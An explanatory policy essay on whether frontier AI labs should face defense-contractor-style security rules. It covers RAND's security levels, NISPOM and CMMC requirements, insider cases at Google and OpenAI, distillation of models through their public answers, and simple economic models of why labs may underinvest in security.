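# Whether frontier AI labs should be secured like defense contractors

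## What does it mean to secure a company like a defense contractor?

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These labs hold files and know-how that foreign governments want, and they mostly protect them as other software companies do, with security teams and standards of their own choosing. The US government is stricter with companies that handle its secrets. It vets their staff and management, limits foreign control over them, inspects them, and can cut off their contracts. People in American AI policy disagree about whether labs belong under a similar regime, and they often have different regimes in mind.

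### What a lab has to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which make it work. The research organization RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they hold the results of all the expensive work of building a model in one file. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for training and without the lab's monitoring or usage limits. The thief would still need the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per 750 words or so.

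Model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large. The largest models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, and few people ever need to read a whole one. RAND therefore suggests that a lab could let approved researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, provided the server limits how much data leaves it. In one of RAND's examples, the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, someone who copied nonstop for a year would take about 3.5 gigabytes, roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. But RAND warns that a compressed copy still performs decently and a fraction of a model may already be dangerous, so a lab should assume that the effective size of its weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

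Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the RAND report on weights, includes in this category new model designs, better ways of cleaning data, techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and ways to make a finished model cheaper to use. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, such methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

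These secrets are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable could be explained aloud in a few sentences. A cap on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from talking too freely at a party. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently put human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, friendly questions at conferences) at the top of their list of threats.

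Stolen weights immediately give a thief the capability of one model, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. So a state with a large AI industry gains more from a stolen method than a criminal gang does, though the gang could sell it.

Labs also need to protect the systems on which they train and deploy models. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service that customers use over the internet, and copies that run on another organization's premises. Different people and software have access to the weights in each setting. Labs must also keep secret what they will train next, where they will build data centers, and what their tests of unreleased models found. A rival government could use this information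 to judge how far ahead a lab is and what to target, though not to run a model.

Theft and sabotage call for different defenses. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original untouched, so the owner may never learn of it, as the trade outlet SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the 2024 report. A saboteur wants to change or stop something, which could mean altering the weights, slipping corrupted examples into the training data, or knocking out a data center. Limits on what leaves a server do little against sabotage, since a saboteur is trying to get something in. Both RAND reports concentrate on theft. Some of the measures they recommend, such as regularly comparing software against a trusted master copy, would also catch tampering, but a lab could score well on RAND's scale and still train on poisoned data.

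### RAND's security levels and the attackers behind them

RAND's 2024 report introduced the vocabulary that most of this debate now uses. It sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
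| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted hacking | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
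| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people whose expertise runs years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are an awkward fit for the SL3 row because a disgruntled researcher has no team or budget but already has access. RAND put them in this class because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate.

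State attackers (intelligence services, militaries and groups that work for them) occupy the last two rows. The strongest class has a hundred times the budget of the class below it, plus infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve the SL5 type for a handful of targets. A requirement to be "secure against China" is therefore incomplete, because the level a lab needs depends on how badly a foreign service wants what the lab has.

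What the levels ask of a lab changes in kind as they rise:

- At SL2, weights live only on servers, never on laptops, and the lab applies ordinary good practice everywhere.
- At SL3, the lab assumes that some attackers are already inside. It screens staff, forces researchers to work with the weights through restricted interfaces, and lets no more than 20 people make copies.
- At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software and hardware at critical points, builds four independent layers of defense, and vets its investors.
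- At SL5, weights outside production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that, besides money, doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's scale works well as a shared vocabulary but is much weaker as a guarantee that a given list of measures will stop an attack. RAND chose the people, time and budget figures to define the classes of attack, not to measure what past operations required. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff from the labs. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.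 RAND's wording also becomes more cautious at the top of the scale. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attacks of its class.

RAND has not replaced the scale since. A June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added acknowledgments and some appendix material. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and the five levels unchanged and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets. A lab may reasonably aim for different levels for the two assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets. The top level for secrets intrudes more on daily life than the top level for weights, because it has to control people and conversations. The benchmark for that level includes vetted staff, no remote work on the protected secrets, travel restrictions and on-site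 living quarters.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on RAND's work by starting to turn the top level into a standard that a data center could follow. The first version concentrates on requirements that a lab must plan years in advance, such as construction and hardware purchases.

### What the government requires of a defense contractor

American companies that handle classified information must follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal regulation whose current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Five agencies enforce it: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

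A company first needs a facility clearance, which is a finding by one of those agencies that it may have access to classified information. Under the manual's section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company has to need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. A lab therefore could not get a clearance just because it wanted to adopt the contractor rules as good practice.

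A sponsored company still has to qualify. It must be organized under American law, be located on American territory and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat program all need personal clearances. Storing classified material requires a further approval, so a cleared company might not hold any on its premises. If the company has a parent, the agency examines the two separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance.

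The government clears contractor employees individually. Employees may see classified information only after the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and their work requires that particular information (a condition known as "need-to-know"). Vetting continues after the clearance is granted, with periodic reinvestigations and automated record checks. When the government issued the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) as a regulation, it extended the duty to report certain activities, including foreign travel and foreign contacts, to all cleared contractor staff. Employees who do no classified work need no clearance, although export-control law may separately limit what foreign nationals among them can see (the "deemed export" rule).

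The government also checks whether a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). According to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, this exists when a foreign interest "has the power to direct or decide" matters in an American company in ways that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. Companies must disclose such ties. FOCI rules out a clearance only if it goes so far that granting one would be "inconsistent with the national interest", and the agency may accept measures that reduce the influence. Under a proxy agreement, for instance, cleared American citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps some say in the business, and the government conducts a stricter review before releasing its most sensitive categories of information.

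A lot of defense work involves sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings and specifications, which the government calls controlled unclassified information (CUI). A National Institute of Standards and Technology standard, NIST SP 800-171, lists what contractors must do to protect CUI on their own computers. The Defense Department checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The program rule took effect in December 2024, and the department began adding CMMC requirements to new contracts in November 2025. Level 1 covers basic protection of ordinary contract information, and Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3, which the department was still drafting when RAND wrote in 2024, adds requirements aimed at skilled and persistent attackers. Some companies may assess themselves at the lower levels, but government assessors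 handle Level 3.

RAND's scale gives a rough idea of how much protection these standards provide. Its SL3 benchmark includes both SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3, alongside many other measures. So a lab that met the full contractor standard for unclassified information would have some of what it needs against criminals and insiders, but it would still be well short of what RAND thinks it needs against a foreign intelligence service.

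The standard cybersecurity clause in defense contracts also gives a company 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about a cyber incident that affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it. Under the NISPOM, cleared companies must report any loss or compromise of classified information as well. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects cleared companies on the department's behalf. Jones, in *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide for employers on a job site for cleared workers, stresses that since February 2021 assessors have measured companies against a regulation rather than a manual whose points a company could dispute.

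The main penalty is loss of business. If the agency invalidates a facility clearance, the company cannot bid on or receive new classified contracts, and it may continue existing ones only if the government customer agrees. If the agency revokes the clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Losing this business would probably put a firm that depends on classified contracts out of business, but the threat is a much weaker deterrent for a company that earns nearly all of its revenue from commercial customers.

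### The duties follow the information

All of these obligations apply to particular information and the contracts that involve it. The eCFR text applies the NISPOM to classified information that the government discloses to a contractor or that the contractor develops in government work. Its definition of CUI excludes information in a company's own systems unless it came from an executive agency or the company created or holds it on an agency's behalf. CMMC assessors examine the systems that handle protected information, and those that help secure them, rather than the company's whole network.

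Suppose a lab wins one classified contract, to adapt its best model for an intelligence agency. It obtains a facility clearance, has thirty engineers vetted, and installs a copy of the model on an approved network in a guarded building. The lab could comply with every rule while the commercial version of the same model runs on ordinary cloud servers and several hundred researchers without clearances work on its successor. If the lab has fine-tuned the government's copy on classified data, that copy contains information worth protecting separately. Otherwise, the two copies have largely the same weights, and a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to attack the guarded one.

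The government probably could not close this gap just by declaring the commercial weights classified. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. Weights that a private company trains with its own money for its own customers do not obviously qualify. Giving the labs more defense work would not by itself bring those weights under the rulebook. That would probably take either a contract written broadly enough to cover them or new legislation.

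### Three things people mean by the phrase

The most literal reading of securing labs "like defense contractors" is applying the contractor rulebook to them. The government would place labs, or at least their frontier work, under a defense-style regime, meaning a binding package of clearances, limits on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), protected networks, inspections and penalties. The advantage of this regime is that it already exists, with agencies and inspectors in place. But someone would have to rewrite its scope, because the current rules would not cover most of what a lab owns.

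Others mean equivalent protection. They care whether a capable state could steal the weights, and the legal route matters little to them. For example, the SL5 benchmark is protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence material, but RAND presents its benchmarks as guidance and disclaims any compliance regime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a similar effort, a nonprofit project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from the labs, data center operators and national security leaders, are drafting a technical roadmap to SL5. A lab could in principle reach SL5 without ever holding a facility clearance, and could remain far below it after years of holding one.

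A state role is a separate matter, in which the government does part of the security work. It vets staff, shares intelligence about attacks, tests defenses with its own hackers, or pays for facilities that no company would build alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, argues for a national effort to reach SL5, the top level. If labs cannot reach SL5 without the national security community, as RAND expects, then anyone who calls for equivalent protection at that level is also calling for at least some government help.

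How much the government helps secure a company is a separate choice from whether it imposes the contractor rulebook. The government could send advisers whom the company is free to ignore, or it could post its own guards at the data center and decide who enters. It could do either without the rulebook. Under the rulebook, the company's own employees run security day to day. The government clears them and inspects their work but does not command them.

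## How exposed are frontier labs to state attackers?

The case for putting labs under stricter security depends partly on whether foreign states are breaching them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The prosecutions and official warnings of the following eleven months have not added a confirmed case.

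The public evidence consists of one proven theft of Google's data-center secrets, a pending prosecution of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, and several warnings from current and former officials. The jury verdict in the Google case deserves the most weight because the defense could answer the evidence. The criminal complaint in the OpenAI case gives only the prosecution's side, and the officials may be relying on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

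### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its models: its custom chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the network cards that connect them. The trade secrets in the case concerned this infrastructure, not model weights.

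About a month after he began copying the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own Chinese AI company. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he hid both ties from Google, and that an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

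In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He ruled that prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which the charge requires. He left the trade-secret convictions in place.

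Chhabria's ruling depended on what Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe", according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Some of the most suggestive evidence dates from after that period. Ding applied to a government talent program in Shanghai only in late 2023, when he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. The application is about as consistent with stealing for his own startup and then seeking state backing as it is with spying. His lawyers denied even the commercial motive, arguing at trial that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

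In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026), but at sentencing on September 1 he called it systematic and brazen. He sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

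Describing Ding as a convicted spy for China is therefore out of date. The case still shows that one employee could take confidential files from Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, for most of a year. RAND's SL3 should stop this kind of insider, and it is two levels below the one meant to stop a top-priority state operation. But the copying ended in 2023, so the case is weak evidence about Google's controls today.

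### The recorder at OpenAI

The methods alleged in the OpenAI case look more like traditional spying, but prosecutors have not yet proved any of the allegations in court. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined the company in 2025, put it there about two days earlier.

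In the complaint, prosecutors allege that security cameras showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Later that day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Prosecutors also allege that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build and hide recording equipment, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

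The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with working for a state, but they have raised possible Saudi connections. When they opposed bail in October, they said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets Alfozan's wife and baby used to leave the country the day after his arrest. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

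UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, adds that investigators pointed to his access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and his queries in an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state AI company. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail. The defense replied that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship.

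By late November the spying theory looked weaker. On November 24 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with a GPS monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors had told the court the week before that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

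The defense described that concession more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defense as saying in its motion that prosecutors had found "no new evidence" for those theories. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume the investigation complete. At the November hearing, they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and that he had trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court has scheduled the trial to begin on January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

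Prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings were made throughout September, but the device behind the television had been there for about two days. If they are right, someone was recording inside OpenAI for weeks before anyone noticed, although some of the recordings could be of meetings that Alfozan attended legitimately. Securing the model weights would not have prevented this, because a recorder in a meeting room can capture algorithmic secrets that people discuss there.

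Two other prosecutions are less directly relevant. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, a grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and prosecutors say that confidential data went to Iran. Those charges are also unproven, and they concern technology companies generally rather than AI models. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo guilty of spying for Saudi officials while he worked at Twitter. The officials wanted user information that would unmask critics on the platform, rather than the company's technology.

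### What officials have warned about

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Former officials know how foreign intelligence services work and what American agencies can do about them, but a general warning that spies are targeting labs is weaker evidence than a confirmed break-in.

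If American counterintelligence has fallen behind, as its critics say, more spying on labs probably goes unnoticed, which strengthens the case for action. But the same weakness would make a defense-style regime harder to run, because the government would have to vet the labs' staff, inspect their sites and watch thousands more people.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that state-sponsored and commercial espionage are both "realities" that AI companies and the government must guard against. He cited the OpenAI case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable.

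Advocates have gone further than the officials. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, called the labs' exposure a national security threat, and her group has also raised concerns about the labs' foreign employees. Mint reported that she argued a spy could learn a lot from a lab's plans and partners without stealing a model. She is probably right, but her argument adds no evidence that spies have obtained such information.

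### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, a method of copying that involves no break-in.

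To distill a rival's model, a company prepares a large set of questions and sends them through ordinary customer accounts. It stores the answers, along with the reasoning steps if the service displays them. It then trains its own model (the "student") to give the same answers. For a question x with a recorded answer made up of words y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss

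L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to each next word, or fragment of a word, in the recorded answer, given the question and the preceding text. The student is trained without the original model's weights and can have a different size and design. It tends to resemble the original most closely on the kinds of questions that the company asked.

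Even securing a lab's weights to SL5 would not make distillation through its public service any harder, because the copier only needs the answers that the lab sends to its customers. A cap on outgoing data would not help either, because a million answers of 750 words each come to about 4.5 gigabytes of text, less than half a percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. A copier could also spread the requests over thousands of accounts.

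The useful defenses are to check who the lab's customers are, look for groups of accounts that ask coordinated questions, hide the model's reasoning, or withhold the best models from the public. All of these inconvenience legitimate customers to some degree. Attackers are also hard to distinguish from them, because a company testing a model before buying it may also send thousands of systematic questions.

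Distillation gives the copier much less than theft would. It doesn't work on a model that the lab hasn't deployed, and it doesn't directly reveal how the lab trained the original. It also isn't necessarily a state attack. The agencies named companies based in China, but that doesn't mean Chinese intelligence ran the operation, even if the Chinese state benefits from the results.

### How much the lack of known thefts proves

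A competent state service would try to keep a theft of weights secret, so the lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it sounds. How much less depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent estimate that a state has already stolen weights from a leading lab, and thinks that such a theft would become public one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the fact that no theft has become public should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent. If thefts became public nine times in ten, it should fall to about 4 percent. (The numbers are made up to show the size of the effect.)

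The true chance that a theft by a state would become public is probably nearer the low figure. The lab would have to notice the copying, and then someone would have to tell the public. Defense contractors must report compromises, but that duty does not cover a lab's commercial weights. If an American agency learned of the theft by spying on the thief, it would have good reason to keep quiet, since disclosure could reveal its source.

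But the estimate does not go up in either version of the calculation. There would be no public trace whether a theft was perfectly hidden or never happened. Someone who believes that China already has the weights of a leading American model needs other grounds, such as what China's intelligence services can do and how well the labs defend themselves.

The insider cases are also a skewed sample. The FBI can arrest an engineer who lives in California, but it can rarely arrest a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service from abroad. The suspects it has caught were not very careful. According to prosecutors, Alfozan left a recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. Outsiders would see the same pattern whether only amateurs were targeting the labs or professionals were also targeting them without being caught.

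The distillation warning is modest evidence that Chinese AI companies don't already have the weights of the best American models, since they would then have less reason to collect those models' answers. It tells us little about the Chinese state, because an intelligence service might keep stolen weights for its own use. No top state service has been publicly caught stealing weights from a lab, so the belief that labs are exposed to these services rests mostly on RAND's judgment of what they can do.

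### Which routes contractor rules would close

A defense-style regime would help most against insiders, the threat with the best public evidence. The reporting rules for cleared staff would have required Ding to tell the government about his dealings in China. He could have lied, as he did to Google, but he would have had to deceive investigators who can see far more records than an employer can. The government also controls entry to rooms where people discuss its most sensitive secrets and bans personal electronics from them, which would have made it harder to plant a recorder. But vetting does not catch everyone. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held clearances throughout the years they spied for Moscow.

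The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence address a risk that has led to no known theft. According to The Straits Times, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired the lab in February 2026. Nobody has alleged that Humain misused the investment. If xAI had sought a facility clearance, the government could have reviewed the stake and required limits on Humain's influence.

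The contractor rules for unclassified networks would help only a little against state hackers, since they make up just part of RAND's SL3 benchmark. Keeping the weights on isolated networks, as the government does with its most sensitive files, would help much more. But a lab that sells a model over the internet can't isolate every copy of it.

Contractor rules would do almost nothing about distillation, because they determine who may hold protected information, and a distiller is a customer using a product the lab has chosen to sell. To stop distillation, the government would need to regulate access to the models, for example by requiring labs to verify their customers' identities.

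## Would AI companies buy enough security on their own?

Foreign spies also want the secrets of drug companies and chip designers, which mostly protect themselves at their own expense because they would bear the loss. The argument for treating AI labs differently is that the market for security fails in their case. It rests on four separate claims:

- Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the lab, so the lab has too little reason to prevent it.
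- A lab that slows down to improve its security loses ground to rivals that don't.
- Labs keep what they learn about attacks to themselves, although other labs could use it.
- Some defenses, such as classified intelligence and the power to arrest people, are not for sale.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that the bodies that set up security regimes in other high-risk industries believed market forces were not enough. That belief may not hold for AI labs, because they are richer than most companies in those industries and have more to lose.

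### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision causes to people other than the one who makes it. A lab whose weights are stolen might lose customers to a cheap copy, but other people might lose more, and their losses would not appear in the lab's accounts. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argued that China's military could use stolen models, that its hackers could use them against American infrastructure, and that its developers could use them to get around American limits on chip exports.

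A small model shows how this affects spending. A firm spends s on security, which leaves a probability p(s) that someone steals its weights. If a theft would cost the firm L, the firm does best by minimizing

s + p(s)L.

If a theft would also cost everyone else E, society does best when the firm minimizes

s + p(s)(L + E).

In an invented example, with all amounts in billions of dollars, a theft costs the firm L = 10 and the rest of society E = 90. If the firm spends s on security, the probability of theft is p(s) = 0.5e^(−2s), so a firm that spends nothing faces an even chance of theft. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves it a dollar in expected losses, which happens when 10e^(−2s) = 1. It therefore spends ½ ln 10, or about $1.15 billion, which leaves a 5 percent risk of theft. For society's total loss of 100, the same calculation gives ½ ln 100, or about $2.30 billion,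 and a risk of 0.5 percent.

Doubling its budget to reach that level would cost the firm another $1.15 billion and save it only $450 million in expected losses. A firm that cared only about its shareholders would refuse, even though the extra spending would cut everyone else's expected losses by about $4 billion. The government could require that level of security through a binding standard, or subsidize it. In principle it could also make the firm pay for the harm to others, but a court would struggle to trace a foreign cyberattack to one stolen model, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

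The size of E is disputable. If a Chinese company sold a copied model cheaply, some of the lab's lost profit would go to the copier's customers as savings. An American official might ignore that gain, while an economist who counted everyone's welfare would subtract it. The harm is also partly temporary, because a thief gains only the time it would have needed to build an equally good model. The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind in 2025. With a lag like that, most of the damage from one stolen model would come within a year, unless the thief used the model to speed up its own research.

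### How much more a firm should spend

The example is a version of a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. They started from a firm's expected loss before it spends more on security. This is vL, where v is the chance of a breach at that point and L is the loss a breach would cause. They showed that, for two broad classes of functions linking spending to risk, the firm should never spend more than vL/e, or about 37 percent of that expected loss. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a restatement of the model, mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions.

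The firm in the example starts with an expected loss of $5 billion, so its cap is about $1.84 billion. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, includes a paper that adds externalities, or losses to others, to the model. Counting these losses in the example raises the expected loss tenfold, to $50 billion, and the cap to about $18.4 billion. But the best amount to spend only doubles, because every additional $1.15 billion cuts the remaining risk by 90%.

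Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the authors' university, still presents 37 percent as a practical benchmark for executives, but it is a poor one for a lab deciding whether to move up a level on RAND's scale. The cap only holds if security improves gradually with spending, and much of SL5 does not work that way. For example, a network is not isolated if even one connection has been overlooked.

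Suppose instead that an SL5 facility costs $8 billion and removes the risk entirely, while anything cheaper does nothing. The facility is worth building for society, which faces an expected loss of $50 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it should build nothing. When protection can only be added in large steps, a firm that ignores harm to others may skip a step completely instead of doing half of it.

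### Losing ground to rivals

Security takes time as well as money. Researchers work more slowly if they can reach the weights only through restricted interfaces, and a lab may have to postpone a training run until its defenses are ready. Suppose each dollar the firm in the example spends on security also costs it a dollar of business, because customers move to a rival that released its model sooner. The firm now minimizes 2s + p(s)L, so it spends only about $0.80 billion and accepts a 10 percent risk.

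When security measures lose a lab customers, its rivals gain most of that business, so the level of security spending that is best for society hardly changes. If every lab had to take the same measures at the same time, no lab would lose customers to another, and most of this extra cost would disappear. A lab might therefore sincerely want a rule requiring measures that it would not take alone. Labs in China would not have to obey an American rule, though, and the more their models compete with American ones, the less the rule would help.

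The benefit of a lab's security spending also depends on its rivals' security. If two labs have models of similar strength, a foreign intelligence service can attack whichever is easier to breach. The more careful lab then pays for protection that mainly diverts the attack to its competitor. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended security levels based on RAND's scale but warned that some measures would do society much less good unless other developers adopted them too.

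### Keeping quiet about attacks

Suppose a lab discovers that a job applicant is using a false identity. If it warned other labs, they could easily check their own applicants. But the lab gains nothing from warning them unless they share warnings in return, and news of the attempt might worry its customers. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The same people have probably applied elsewhere.

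In a more serious incident in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company's AI systems were designed. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became widely known only when the New York Times reported it the next year.

Labs do publish some of what they learn. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in a largely automated cyberattack. But a company has more reason to report misuse by its customers, which makes it look vigilant, than a break-in, which makes it look careless. The OpenAI case can't show how often labs stay silent, because outsiders never learn about most of the break-ins that labs keep secret.

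This problem is probably the easiest of the four to fix. The Cipher Brief proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, a clearinghouse for threat reports like those other industries already have. If labs didn't report attacks voluntarily, Congress could require them to, without requiring security clearances for their employees.

### Defenses that no company can buy

A lab can hire former intelligence officers, but it can't buy access to current intelligence. If the NSA overheard a foreign intelligence service discussing its new recruit at a lab, only the government could warn the lab. NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, covers this kind of intelligence sharing. A lab also can't obtain a search warrant or tap a suspect's phone. OpenAI could fire Alfozan, but the FBI had to arrest him. American law generally forbids companies from breaking into an attacker's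 computers, even to find out what the attacker took. Only a government can expel another country's diplomats or threaten that country with sanctions.

These limits put a floor under the risk. Change the example so that

p(s) = 0.03 + 0.5e^(−2s).

The extra three percentage points represent operations that only a government could detect or deter. An additional dollar of private spending reduces the risk by as much as before, so neither the firm's chosen level of spending nor society's preferred level changes. But the remaining risk is now 8 percent at the firm's level and 3.5 percent at society's.

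| Case (invented figures, in billions of dollars) | Security spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss to the firm | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm considers only its own loss | 1.15 | 5% | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Firm also loses business to rivals | 0.80 | 10% | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Society's best level | 2.30 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Society's best level, with the floor | 2.30 | 3.5% | 0.35 | 3.15 |

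If a regulator forced the firm to double its spending again, to $4.60 billion, the risk would fall only to just above 3 percent. That extra $2.30 billion would reduce society's expected losses by about $500 million. If counterintelligence agencies instead lowered the floor from 3 percent to 1 percent, expected losses would fall by $2 billion, which no rule about private spending could achieve. State help can't replace private spending either, since a warning from the NSA does little for a lab that keeps its weights on laptops.

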